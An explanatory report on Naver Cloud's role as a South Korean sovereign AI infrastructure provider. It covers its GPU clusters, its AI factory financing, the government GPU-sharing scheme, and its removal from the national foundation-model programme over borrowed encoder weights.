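# Naver Cloud as South Korea's sovereign AI infrastructure provider

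## What is Naver Cloud, and what computing does it run?

Naver Cloud is the cloud-computing and artificial-intelligence arm of Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. Naver started in 1999 and runs the country's leading search engine, as well as shopping, payment and robotics businesses. Its 2025 sales were 12.04 trillion won, about $8.2 billion, according to a company profile published by NVIDIA (2026). Naver Cloud runs the group's data centres, rents computing to outside organisations and trains the group's AI models. It says its customers include Hyundai, the Bank of Korea and the nuclear operator Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (NAVER Cloud, 2026).

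The models are called HyperCLOVA X. A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its answers. In training, the developer sets the weights by having the model predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens, adjusting the weights after every batch to improve the predictions. Inference is running the finished model for users, which continues for as long as the model is in service.

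Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs are processors that do thousands of these multiplications at once, and Naver Cloud gets its GPUs from the American company Nvidia. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs for weeks, connected by a network fast enough to keep them synchronized. Inference can run on smaller groups of machines, but it continues for as long as people use the model.

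Naver Cloud sells all of this as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and change by its own decision. People disagree about how much of it must be made domestically. Kim Yuwon, the company's chief executive, told the Taipei audience, "Sovereign AI models start with sovereign data." The company says it designs and operates six layers itself: data centres, cloud services, supercomputing, models, training data and finished applications. But it describes the supercomputing layer as an environment built on an Nvidia system. How well the word "sovereign" fits therefore depends partly on what the equipment is, who owns it and how much of it exists yet.

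### The machines already running

Naver has run Nvidia GPUs since 2016, starting with the P40 and P4 and adding later models up to the H200. It has used them for both AI and video encoding. Kim Byeong-jun, a Naver Cloud director, gave this history in an interview with 한 (2026), in *[AI 리더스] 네이버클라우드 "아시아 대표 AI 팩토리 기업 도약…글로벌 공략 박차*. He said the company's largest single cluster, a set of GPUs wired together closely enough to share one job, has about 4,000 GPUs.

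An early landmark was the SuperPOD, Nvidia's standard design for joining many of its servers into one supercomputer. Naver says it was the first company in the world to have one, but it gives two dates. NAVER wrote in an October 2025 release that it had commercialised the system in 2019, while Naver Cloud wrote in June 2026 that the company had first deployed it in 2020. A company has to deploy a machine before it can put it to commercial use, so either one date is wrong or the two refer to different installations.

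Naver has two large data centres, GAK Chuncheon and the newer GAK Sejong, where it plans its main AI expansion. Heat is the biggest design problem in such buildings because GPUs turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. GAK Sejong has a control system that switches between three cooling methods with the season. The building draws in cold outdoor air directly in winter and uses outdoor air indirectly, combined with chilled water, in the warmer months. Naver has also been testing immersion cooling, which submerges servers in fluid.

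The other design aim is to contain local faults. Naver calls the arrangement "active-active", an engineering term for duplicate systems that all carry load at once, so that if one fails, the rest continue without waiting for a spare to start. Power, cooling and servers sit in separate, isolated systems, and Naver rearranged the backup power units and distribution lines so that a failure in one cannot spread to the next. This description comes from Naver's own release, which gives no figures for outages or energy use.

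The most powerful cluster that Naver Cloud has described is the "B200 4K cluster", announced in January 2026, which has 4,224 Nvidia B200 GPUs of the Blackwell generation. Digital Today reported the company's claim that the cluster's computing scale is comparable to that of top-ranking machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. The comparison is of size, not measured rank. The TOP500 ranks machines by a test in 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Digital Today also reported that NHN Cloud, a Korean rival, has joined about 4,000 GPUs into a single cluster in a government-funded project.

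There is good evidence that the B200s are in use. In September 2026 a consortium led by Naver Cloud began pretraining a cybersecurity model on 4,000 of Naver Cloud's B200s, 256 GPUs from the government and 256 H200s from LG, according to Financial News (2026). More hardware has arrived since the cluster opened. Naver's infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 29.1% higher than a year earlier, and 정 (2026), in *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원 [종합]* attributes the rise partly to deliveries of computing equipment for internal use and to newly opened server space. The results do not include the number of GPUs delivered.

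### How quickly the cluster could train a model

Naver Cloud says the new cluster would train a model with 72 billion parameters in about a month and a half, compared with about 18 months on its earlier main infrastructure of 2,048 older A100 GPUs. Asia Business Daily noted that both figures come from internal simulations. A standard rule of thumb provides a rough check on them, and can also be used to estimate training on 4,000 GPUs for a model that Naver Cloud has released.

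Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. As each token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter for each token, for a total of about six.

HyperCLOVA X 32B Think has 32 billion parameters. It accepts images as well as text, and Naver Cloud has published its weights under a licence that allows commercial use on certain conditions. The NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team (2026), in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, describe four stages of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The first stage alone used 6 trillion tokens. That gives

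6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

GPUs run below their rated speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If a B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and achieves 40% of this in practice, 4,000 of them would deliver 3.6 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the first stage in about 320,000 seconds, a little under four days. The same work would take about 52 days on 2,048 A100s, each rated at 312 trillion operations per second.

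This is an estimate of what the cluster could do. In their account of pretraining, the team do not name the machines they used. Three more stages followed, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and these all add to the total.

Naver Cloud's simulated training times are reasonably plausible under the same assumptions. On paper the new cluster is about 14 times as fast as the old one, and the company claims a factor of 12. In 18 months, the A100s could train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 28 trillion tokens, and in six weeks the B200s could train it on about 33 trillion. These amounts are similar to each other and ordinary for a modern training run. The added speed lets developers make more attempts. In a month the new cluster could run the first stage of 32B Think eight times, while the old one would have completed a little more than half of it.

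### The 60,000 GPUs of October 2025

The cluster is small compared with the figure most often cited for Naver Cloud, its plan to deploy more than 60,000 NVIDIA GPUs for sovereign AI and physical AI (AI that controls robots and industrial machinery). NVIDIA (2025) announced the plan on October 31, 2025, during the APEC summit in Gyeongju, as part of more than 260,000 GPUs that South Korean buyers would add. Naver Cloud's share was the largest. Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group accounted for about 50,000 each, and the government for another 50,000, some of which Naver Cloud hosts.

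The plan had no delivery date, and a week later Kim Yuwon told reporters that the timetable was still open. He said that if all 60,000 GPUs arrived overnight, the company would still have to find data centres to put them in, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud*. He also said that 60,000 would not be enough for what Naver wanted to do. The total includes the RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia markets for robotics and industrial simulation, alongside other Blackwell GPUs, so it can't be treated as fifteen times the capacity of the B200 cluster.

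### The AI factory

Naver Cloud's largest project is the expansion of GAK Sejong as an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre designed to train and run AI models at large scale. The industry measures such sites by the electrical power they can supply. On June 7, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) and Naver announced that the expansion would start at 55 megawatts and later move to gigawatt scale. It would follow DSX, an Nvidia blueprint that covers the chips, the software and the building around them. In late July, the two companies, joined by the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, raised the planned first phase to 200 megawatts by 2028 and gave their long-term ambition as 1 gigawatt.

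In July, none of the outside funding was certain. Nvidia planned to invest $1 billion in Naver, subject to customary closing conditions and to Naver finalising at least $9 billion of committed financing from other sources. Brookfield had signed a nonbinding term sheet to provide up to $9 billion. Naver was to cover the rest.

Both deals have since closed. On October 27 Naver and Brookfield replaced their term sheet with a signed contract. *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약, 엔비디아 지분 투자* (김, 2026) describes its terms. Brookfield creates a special-purpose company, provisionally named Asset Co., owns all its shares and provides up to $9 billion. Asset Co. acquires the GPUs and data-centre capacity. Naver Cloud rents computing from Asset Co., resells it to customers and pays Asset Co. a fee linked to its revenue from the business. Naver, the parent of Naver Cloud, guarantees those fees until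 the end of 2034, up to 18.74 trillion won, or 64.73% of Naver's equity. Naver will also report Asset Co. as a subsidiary in its accounts, on the ground that it controls the company despite owning none of it.

Naver says the guarantee is meant to build trust and involves no actual spending, but that is true only while Naver Cloud can pay. The guaranteed sum is about 1.5 times Brookfield's maximum investment of about 12 trillion won. How much of the risk stays with Naver depends on how far the fees would drop if revenue fell short, which 김 does not report.

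The contract met Nvidia's main condition. On November 6, Nvidia, which also supplies Naver's GPUs, paid the full 1.34 trillion won for 6,558,435 new shares, about 4.13% of Naver. According to *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로* (정, 2026), this makes Nvidia the third-largest shareholder, behind the National Pension Service and the American asset manager BlackRock and ahead of Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, whose stake shrinks to about 3.8%.

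Nvidia paid 204,500 won a share for its investment, but a week later the price had fallen to 172,500 won. *2조원 AI 계약 따낸 네이버···젠슨 황 사임에 협력 향방 주목* (이, 2026) connects the fall with a 20.9% drop in Naver's quarterly operating profit and the resignation of Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had led his company's side of the partnership.

Naver announced its first customer on November 12. Lee (2026), in *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm*, reports that the buyer is an American AI inference company, which Naver has not named, and that the contract is worth 2 trillion won for 20 megawatts of computing, starting in 2027. Naver is talking to more than ten other companies. According to 정 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] 네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력*, chief executive Choi Soo-yeon said on the earnings call that Naver had finished finding customers for the initial 2027 volume.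 Since this contract covers only 20 of the 55 megawatts due that year, "initial volume" presumably means less than the whole first phase.

The contract is large for Naver, at about a sixth of its annual sales, but it covers only a small part of what Naver has guaranteed. 전 (2026) points out in *최수연이 내세운 ‘2조 AI 수주’...브룩필드는 첫 고객 계약보다 긴 네이버 보증을 받았다* that the contract runs for four to five years, depending on the chip, while the guarantee to Brookfield can last eight. If Naver Cloud sold all 200 megawatts at the same price, it would take in about 20 trillion won over those four or five years, only slightly more than the guaranteed sum, before paying for electricity and staff. It would then have to find buyers again, for GPUs that are by then several years old. The plan can work if demand for computing stays as strong as it is now, but Naver is exposed to losses if demand weakens around 2031.

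It is unclear how many GPUs 200 megawatts will power. 변 (2026), in *네이버, 브룩필드·엔비디아서 14조 투자 유치…200㎿ AI 팩토리 구축*, gives about 100,000, or 2 kilowatts per GPU including cooling and networking. Naver Cloud's engineers have since described a server room of 1,008 GPUs that draws 3.3 to 4 megawatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would support only 50,000 to 60,000 GPUs. A mix of chips may explain the gap, because Nvidia's July announcement includes both Blackwell GPUs and their successors, Vera Rubin, which use more power. The 60,000 GPUs from October 2025 don't appear in that announcement, so adding the two totals could count the same machines twice.

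*네이버클라우드, "2030년 AI 팩토리 GW급 확대⋯2027년 55MW 가동* (최, 2026) reports the figures the engineers gave at a press briefing on November 26. Naver Cloud cannot simply install the new machines in its existing rooms. A rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, uses less than 10 kilowatts in those rooms, while a Vera Rubin rack uses more than 200. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so from 2027 new rooms will pipe coolant across metal plates that sit on the chips. With this cooling, the 1,008 GPUs fit into about 150 square metres, compared with about 860 in an air-cooled room. Supplying the power is also difficult, because all the GPUs in a cluster can briefly draw one and a half to two times their rated power when they start a task together, Kim Byeong-jun told 한.

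As of the end of November 2026, the AI factory had funding, a first customer and a room design, but no capacity in service. Naver Cloud plans to have 55 megawatts in the first half of 2027, 200 in 2028 and gigawatt scale by 2030. 최's report gives no date for the start of construction. According to *네이버, ‘실행’하는 AI 에이전트로 승부수…AI 팩토리 수익화 속도* (박, 2026), Choi said that the data-centre capacity under contract already exceeds the 2028 target and that commercial service can begin soon after the GPUs arrive. Naver has secured this space and power for itself, and has so far announced a buyer for 20 of the 200 megawatts planned for 2028.

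The last step would take the project beyond its present site. *네이버-엔비디아, AI 인프라 동맹 확대⋯기가와트급 AI 팩토리 추진* (정, 2026) reports that in June Naver described the full plan as at least four times the scale of the Sejong data centre. If "full" means 1 gigawatt, Sejong would hold at most 250 megawatts, and the rest would have to go elsewhere in Korea or abroad. Most of the customers may also be abroad. Nvidia and Naver have presented the project as sovereign infrastructure for Korean industry and government, but Kim Byeong-jun told 한 that Naver Cloud will build the business mainly around private customers worldwide, especially companies that need from a few megawatts to several tens of megawatts.

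## How does the Korean government get GPUs through Naver Cloud?

The South Korean government pays for GPUs that Naver Cloud orders, installs in its own data centre and operates for about five years alongside its own machines. Researchers and small firms apply for time on the government's GPUs through a public programme. The government pays no operating fee but lets Naver Cloud use some of them in return. Naver Cloud is one of five suppliers with this kind of deal, along with NHN Cloud, Kakao, Samsung SDS and Elice Group.

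### From purchase to use

Each round starts with a call for bids from the Ministry of Science and ICT and its agency NIPA, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which manages the contracts. They score the proposals, inspect the bidders' data centres and negotiate the costs. The winners then order the GPUs with public money. In June 2025 a ministry official said the companies keep a share in place of five years of operating expenses and may use that share to develop their own AI or to make money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN, Naver Cloud, Kakao, and Coupang Join Bidding for '10,000 GPU Operation'*.

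The state appears to own the machines, including the ones the companies use. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October* reports that under the 2025 plan, NIPA holds the right to use the GPUs and allows the companies some use of their own. An OECD catalogue entry, *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), describes the government's GPUs at NHN Cloud as "government-owned". Naver Cloud likewise describes what it acquired in 2026 as a right of use. It is less clear who gets the machines when the agreements end.

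An expert panel's scores, not Naver Cloud, determine who uses the government's share. The official guide for applicants, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), sets out the process. The Korea Association for ICT Promotion (KAIT) takes the applications, and the panel marks them out of 100: 40 points for technical and social impact, 30 for contribution to the wider AI industry and 30 for feasibility. Firms based outside the Seoul region get one extra point. The GPUs go to the highest scorers with at least 70. Applicants may ask for H200s or B200s but can't choose the supplier. In practice, the type of chip may determine the supplier, because all the H200s bought in 2025 went to Naver Cloud.

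A project can get between 16 and 256 H200s, or between 16 and 128 B200s. Small and medium-sized firms pay KAIT 800,000 won a month for each B200, and firms whose chief executive is 39 or younger pay half. The guide's price list has no rate for universities or for H200s. Even the full fee is heavily subsidised. Five years at that rate would come to 48 million won per B200, while NHN Cloud's B200s cost the state more than 130 million won each, judging by the budget and GPU count in The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud Selected as Largest Provider in Government GPU Procurement Project*.

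Users may train and test models, but they may not run a commercial service on the GPUs or resell them. The programme can reassign GPUs that users leave idle. Naver Cloud can rent out its own share commercially.

### The two rounds

In 2025 the ministry committed 1.46 trillion won to 13,136 GPUs at three companies. Naver Cloud's share was 3,056 H200s, of which 2,296 were for government use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, and NHN to Secure GPUs with 1.5 Trillion Won Budget*. NHN Cloud got two and a half times as many GPUs, all newer B200s, and more than two thirds of the money. It also agreed to build the portal that all three companies use. These GPUs are separate from the 260,000 that Nvidia promised at the APEC summit that October.

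The 2026 round was worth 2.08 trillion won and went to Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, a start-up. According to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 정부 GPU 확충에 네이버·삼성·엘리스 선정…내년 베라루빈 도입*, the round totals 9,704 GPUs, of which 6,376 are for the government and 3,328 for the companies. Naver Cloud got the largest allocation, and it operates the machines until 2031, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*.

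| Round | Company | GPUs | Government use | Company use | Company's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 2,296 | 760 | 25% |
| 2025 | NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | 6,120 | 1,536 | 20% |
| 2025 | Kakao | 2,424 B200 | 2,040 | 384 | 16% |
| 2026 | Naver Cloud | 1,008 Vera Rubin, 3,112 B300 | 2,544 | 1,576 | 38% |
| 2026 | Samsung SDS and Elice Group together | 1,008 Vera Rubin, 4,576 B300 | 3,832 | 1,752 | 31% |

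Over both rounds, Naver Cloud houses about 29% of the GPUs set aside for the government.

Naver Cloud's share of the chips rose from 25% to 38%, but its share of the computing power may not have risen at all, because the companies keep only B300s and the government gets all the Vera Rubins, which are much faster. Digital Today reports that the ministry counts the whole 2026 purchase as equal to about 19,000 B200s. If a B300 is equal to one B200, each Vera Rubin must equal about 5.6, and Naver Cloud keeps 18% of the computing power it hosts under the deal. If a B300 is equal to one and a half B200s, a Vera Rubin equals about 3.7, and Naver Cloud keeps 28%.

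The average cost per GPU nearly doubled between the rounds, from 111 million won to 214 million, partly because memory and storage became more expensive. But by the same conversion, the state paid about 110 million won for each B200's worth of computing in 2026, less than NHN Cloud's B200s cost the year before.

Some bidders thought the 2026 rules favoured established companies. The ministry gave extra credit for large clusters and required a record of renting out GPUs, which Naver Cloud had from the first round. An official at one of the bidders told Digital Today that winning one government project helps a company win the next, and asked for the work to be spread more widely. The ministry replied that its criteria had nothing to do with whether a company had taken part before. Two of the three winners were new to the scheme. NHN Cloud and Kakao reportedly stayed out because they had trouble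 finding data-centre space, and their absence partly explains Naver Cloud's large allocation.

### What the 245.7 billion won measures

Naver Cloud disclosed a figure of 245.7 billion won for the 2026 agreement. According to *네이버클라우드, 정부 GPU사업서 사용권 1576장 확보* (정, 2026), this is the value of the rights to the 1,576 GPUs. It is not a payment from the government, and it does not cover all 4,120 machines. It works out to 156 million won per GPU, a plausible cost for buying and installing a B300.

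Naver Cloud receives these rights instead of an operating fee, so their value is roughly what the state pays it to host the government's 2,544 GPUs, or about 97 million won per government GPU over five years. If a B300 draws 2 kilowatts and a Vera Rubin 4, including cooling, and power costs 180 won per kilowatt-hour, electricity for all 4,120 GPUs would cost about 80 billion won over five years, a third of the value of the rights. The rest has to cover space, staff, repairs and profit.

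Naver Cloud only receives that value if it has a use for the GPUs. To earn 245.7 billion won by renting them out, it would have to rent out every GPU around the clock for five years at about 3,600 won ($2.40) an hour. That would bring in about 49 billion won a year. The deal is useful to Naver Cloud, but the company doesn't depend on it. Naver's enterprise division, which includes the cloud business, took in 153.7 billion won in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to ZDNet Korea.

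### Deliveries and use so far

Both rounds have run late. The government planned to open the first GPUs to users in October 2025, but the first batch reached Korea around the start of December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea... "Accelerating AI Infrastructure Expansion* (2025). NHN Cloud began supplying users on April 1, 2026. For the second round, the ministry first wanted every service to start within 2026. It now expects the B300s by the end of that year but the Vera Rubins in the first half of 2027, because of Nvidia's release schedule.

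At the end of November 2026, Naver Cloud was still building its Vera Rubin installation at GAK Sejong, according to *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다* (강, 2026). That server room holds 1,008 GPUs, the same number as the government order, so it is probably the same project.

The ministry has given about 3,000 of the first 10,000 government GPUs to programmes run by other ministries, according to Wowtale's *Korea’s National AI Project Puts 264 GPUs Within Reach of SMEs* (2026). These GPUs include 264 B200s that small firms and start-ups can use free of charge through NHN Cloud. The open call for other users closed on March 30, 2026, and the scheme then began accepting applications whenever GPUs became available. These figures don't show how heavily the GPUs are used, and there seems to be no public audit of the scheme yet.

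### Other public work

The government also rents GPUs that companies already own. In April 2025 the ministries' joint plan, 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), set aside 157.6 billion won to lease about 2,000 GPUs for the national foundation-model programme, without naming suppliers. By August 2026 the work had gone to NHN Cloud, a rival of Naver Cloud. Iljun Lee, a director at NHN Cloud, said in The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud* that all four teams left in the programme would train on his company's GPUs. Naver Cloud competed in the programme but is no longer in it.

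Naver Cloud has a smaller part in the National AI Computing Center, a 2.5 trillion won project for 15,000 AI chips. Samsung SDS leads the consortium, and Naver Cloud is one of eight other members, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. Construction began in August 2026 in Haenam, in the far southwest.

Public bodies also buy from Naver Cloud directly. For security-critical work, the Bank of Korea and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power use Neurocloud, a version of Naver's cloud that runs on the customer's premises, according to NAVER (2025).

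### Is operating the machines enough for sovereignty?

In October 2026, Naver Cloud executive Bae Sung-jun (배성준) told a forum in Seoul that the state should buy much more from Korean clouds (최, 2026, *컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"⋯네이버클라우드, 'AI 운영 주권' 개념 제시*). In Bae's view, sovereignty over computing is the power to make decisions, and a country can have it without owning every part. He accepts foreign chips and models as long as people in Korea decide where data is kept, which security rules apply and who can change a service's price or functions.

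Bae divides AI infrastructure into chips and power, data centres, clouds, and models. He says no country can supply all of these from its own technology and capital. Korea has to import chips, but it can choose from a growing number of foreign models with published weights, and it can build a data centre once it has land, electricity and money. A cloud takes longer to develop because operators need years of practice to share machines safely among many customers. Private customers tend to prefer global clouds that match their overseas operations. Foreign companies had 62.1% of the Korean market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021, the latest figure he gives. Korean operators therefore need public demand to maintain their skills. Bae wants agencies to stop buying equipment and instead take out multi-year subscriptions charged by use.

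Naver Cloud would profit from this advice. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Strengthen AI Infrastructure Investment* (2025) reports that Naver's finance chief had already told investors in November 2025 that much of the group's GPU spending would be tied directly to revenue, with GPU services for public institutions as an example. NHN Cloud's Lee similarly wants the government to announce its leasing plans early so that companies can invest.

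The GPU programme partly supports Bae's argument. Korean officials decide who gets the machines, what users pay and when they must return them. A contract with a foreign cloud could contain the same rules, but the operator would also answer to another government. Bae's complaint that agencies buy equipment separately applies less here, because the programme already pools its GPUs and reassigns idle ones. The programme also doesn't show that operators are hard to find. Five companies have won contracts in two years, including a start-up that says it can build a modular data centre in three to four months. However, Bae's claim is about running a full cloud, which is harder than renting out whole GPU servers.

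He also warned against relying on "neoclouds", companies that buy GPUs in bulk to rent out, because their debts and dependence on a few customers could create problems for the country. Naver Cloud's AI factory has some of the same risks because it uses outside financing and has only one announced customer.

The government thinks Korea cannot rely solely on foreign suppliers for chips. Under its 2025 plan, Korean chips would make up as much as half of the National AI Computing Center by 2030. At the groundbreaking, Deputy Prime Minister and Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon promised to develop GPU capacity and Korean chips in parallel (Han, 2026, *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War*). The delay to Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs supports his case, because Korea had the money, the operators and the authority to decide, and still had to wait. Han expected the minister to ask Jensen Huang in person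 for earlier delivery. If supplies stopped, Korean operators could keep their existing GPUs running for years, which is a real form of control, but they could not replace them or add more.

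## Why was Naver Cloud dropped from the national AI model programme, and what has it built since?

The Ministry of Science and ICT dropped Naver Cloud from its national model programme in January 2026 because the company's entry used encoders with weights from other developers. An encoder is the part of a model that turns images or sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver Cloud's scores were high enough for it to continue. It has since trained its own encoders, and in September 2026 it won a separate government project to build AI for cybersecurity.

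### The programme and its rule

The programme, officially called the Independent AI Foundation Model project, aims to produce large general-purpose models that Korea can develop and control by itself. In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft. The state gives them training data and the use of leased GPUs, and eliminates teams in stages until two are left.

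The call for applications defined an independent model as a domestic one whose developer did everything from design through pretraining, according to Digital Today. Developers call this building a model "from scratch", which means training a new network that starts with random weights. A foreign model that a Korean company had fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes, did not count. The rule was harder to apply to Naver Cloud's entry, which joined several networks, than to a single network that handles only text.

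### The two models of December 2025

NAVER announced the entry on December 29, 2025. HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni has 8 billion parameters and takes in and produces text, images and sound. The larger HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

A language model represents each token of text as a vector, a list of numbers, so an image has to be converted to vectors too. In 32B Think, the encoder cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes vectors that describe groups of neighbouring squares. A small layer called an adapter then converts each vector to 5,120 numbers, the length the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model processes these vectors together with the user's question. A large image takes up about 3,000 positions in the model's input. The language model never receives the pixels, so it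 can't recover any detail the encoder left out.

8B Omni also produces images and speech. Its tokenizers turn images and sounds into codes from a fixed list, and the language model learns to predict the next code just as it predicts the next word. A decoder then turns the predicted codes into images or speech.

The technical report *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* compares the larger model with EXAONE 4.0, a text-only model of the same size from LG AI Research:

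| Test | What it covers | 32B Think | EXAONE 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KMMLU | Korean academic and professional exams | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| KoBALT | Korean grammar and usage | 50.6 | 48.3 |
| HAERAE 1.0 | Korean culture and vocabulary | 87.4 | 64.3 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge in English | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Tau² Telecom | Customer service using software tools | 65.1 | 26.1 |

In the report's text, KoBALT is wrongly given as the one Korean benchmark where 32B Think does not beat EXAONE. In the table, 32B Think beats EXAONE on KoBALT but loses to it on KMMLU, which covers the widest range of knowledge.

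The comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is also closer than the text suggests. The table lists Qwen3-VL's KMMLU score as 47.4, with 72.1 in brackets. Naver Cloud marked a response wrong whenever its software could not find an answer in it, so the bracketed figure is probably the score under more lenient marking. If so, Qwen3-VL did slightly better than 32B Think.

### The decision of January 15, 2026

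The ministry marked each team out of 100. Benchmarks counted for 40 points: 10 for tests by a government agency, 20 for 13 international tests that every team took, and 10 for tests against a foreign model each team chose as its target. Ten outside experts read the technical reports and training logs and awarded up to 35 points. Another 49 specialist users, including heads of AI start-ups, tried websites built on the models and awarded up to 25 points.

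The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG AI Research won with 90.2 points and that the five teams averaged 79.7. LG scored 14.4 out of 20 on the 13 common tests, which accounted for more than half of the points it lost. The ministry did not publish Naver Cloud's score, but Digital Today reports that the company was among the top four. The ministry had planned to eliminate one team, which on points alone would have been NC AI.

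The ministry also eliminated Naver Cloud, after a separate check of independence. The technical part of the check required each team to train its model from newly initialised weights, even if the team used open-source designs. The ministry also asked whether Korea could keep developing and running the model without outside interference, and whether the team had followed licences and credited its sources. Naver Cloud failed the technical requirement, although the ministry accepted that the licences of the borrowed encoders were unrestricted.

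### Which parts did Naver Cloud borrow?

The technical report for the smaller model, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), by the NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, gives the origin of each part:

| Part | Origin | Naver Cloud's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Naver Cloud | Full pretraining |
| Vision encoder | Design of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL | Trained further |
| Image tokenizer | TA-Tok, based on Google's SigLIP 2 | None (frozen) |
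| Audio encoder | Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which started from OpenAI's Whisper | None (frozen) |
| Audio tokenizer | Based on Alibaba's SenseVoice | Not stated |

The report credits Qwen2.5-VL only with the vision encoder's design. In early January, critics compared the encoder weights of 32B Think and Alibaba's model and reported high cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, which was evidence that the weights also came from Alibaba. For two lists of weights *a* and *b*, cosine similarity is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. Lists with similar averages can score high by accident, so Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first. Networks that start from separate random weights should have a correlation near zero.

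Naver Cloud confirmed to The Asia Business Daily that it had used Alibaba's encoder. The 8B report also suggests the encoder was already trained, because the team froze it at the start of vision training and trained only the adapter, which would make little sense if the encoder's weights were still random. This supporting evidence matters because such comparisons can be wrong. A similar accusation against Upstage collapsed because of statistical errors, and the accuser apologised.

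The ministry's account differs from the published reports on whether the vision encoder's weights were changed. At its briefing, which Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) transcribes, the ministry said that Naver's report described using the weights of open models unchanged in both the video and audio encoders. The published 8B report matches this account for audio, but it describes a later stage that trained every parameter of the vision encoder and the language model on 1.5 trillion tokens, to teach the model about subjects such as Korean landmarks and dense Korean text. The report for 32B Think also describes the vision encoder as trainable. The published reports may differ from the ones Naver Cloud submitted, which could explain the discrepancy.

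Training the vision encoder further would not have satisfied a from-scratch rule. An encoder that starts with Alibaba's weights can already recognise shapes, letters and objects. Training it on Korean images adjusts those weights in small steps, adding to its abilities without replacing them. Even an excellent Korean encoder made this way wouldn't show that Naver Cloud could have made one without Alibaba's work. The call for applications excluded fine-tuned language models for the same reason.

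The ministry was inconsistent about this standard. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an open model should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with its own data. At the same briefing, the ministry said the problem was that the encoders were frozen, and promised that future scoring would depend on how much of the training a team did itself. Under the second standard, the retrained vision encoder would deserve partial credit. 8B Omni would have had difficulty under either standard because its audio encoder was frozen. The technical report for 32B Think describes no audio encoder, so that model fails only if the weights must start from random values.

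### Naver's defence, and the complaint about the rule

Naver Cloud said the encoder was a replaceable part, comparing it to an optic nerve and the language model to a brain. The company said it had its own vision technology but had chosen Alibaba's encoder because it was a stable, standard component. Critics replied that an encoder also determines which visual details matter, and so does some of the work Naver Cloud attributed to the language model.

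Both sides are partly right. A developer can replace an encoder without retraining the language model from scratch, but the new encoder produces different vectors, so the developer has to train the adapter, and usually the language model, to use them. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder made up about 12% of 32B Think's parameters. That seems too high, because Alibaba's encoder has roughly 0.7 billion parameters, about 2% of 32 billion. The encoder is still essential, since 32B Think cannot process visual input without it.

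The stronger complaint is that the ministry had not explained its rule. On January 7, eight days before the decision, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that there were no specific criteria for "from scratch" and no global standard. Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports criticism that the ministry changed its criteria between choosing the teams and evaluating them. However, Choi Byungho of Korea University thought a strict reading of the original call would probably disqualify the model. The ministry also said Naver Cloud had never asked about encoders in advance. The company explained after the evaluation that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed share was small.

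The call clearly excluded a fine-tuned version of a foreign-made language model, but it apparently did not say whether every attached part had to be new. The ministry settled this only after the teams had submitted their work. Naver Cloud could have avoided the risk by asking, or by entering a text-only model. According to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026), the ministry raised the marks for originality and practical use from 10 to 15 for the second round and had its experts check that entries met a minimum standard of originality.

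Naver accepted the decision and, like Kakao and NC AI, declined to compete for the place that the ministry reopened. People in the industry told Financial News that a latecomer would have to divert staff and computing power to catch up with teams that had been working since the previous year. The start-up Motif Technologies took the place.

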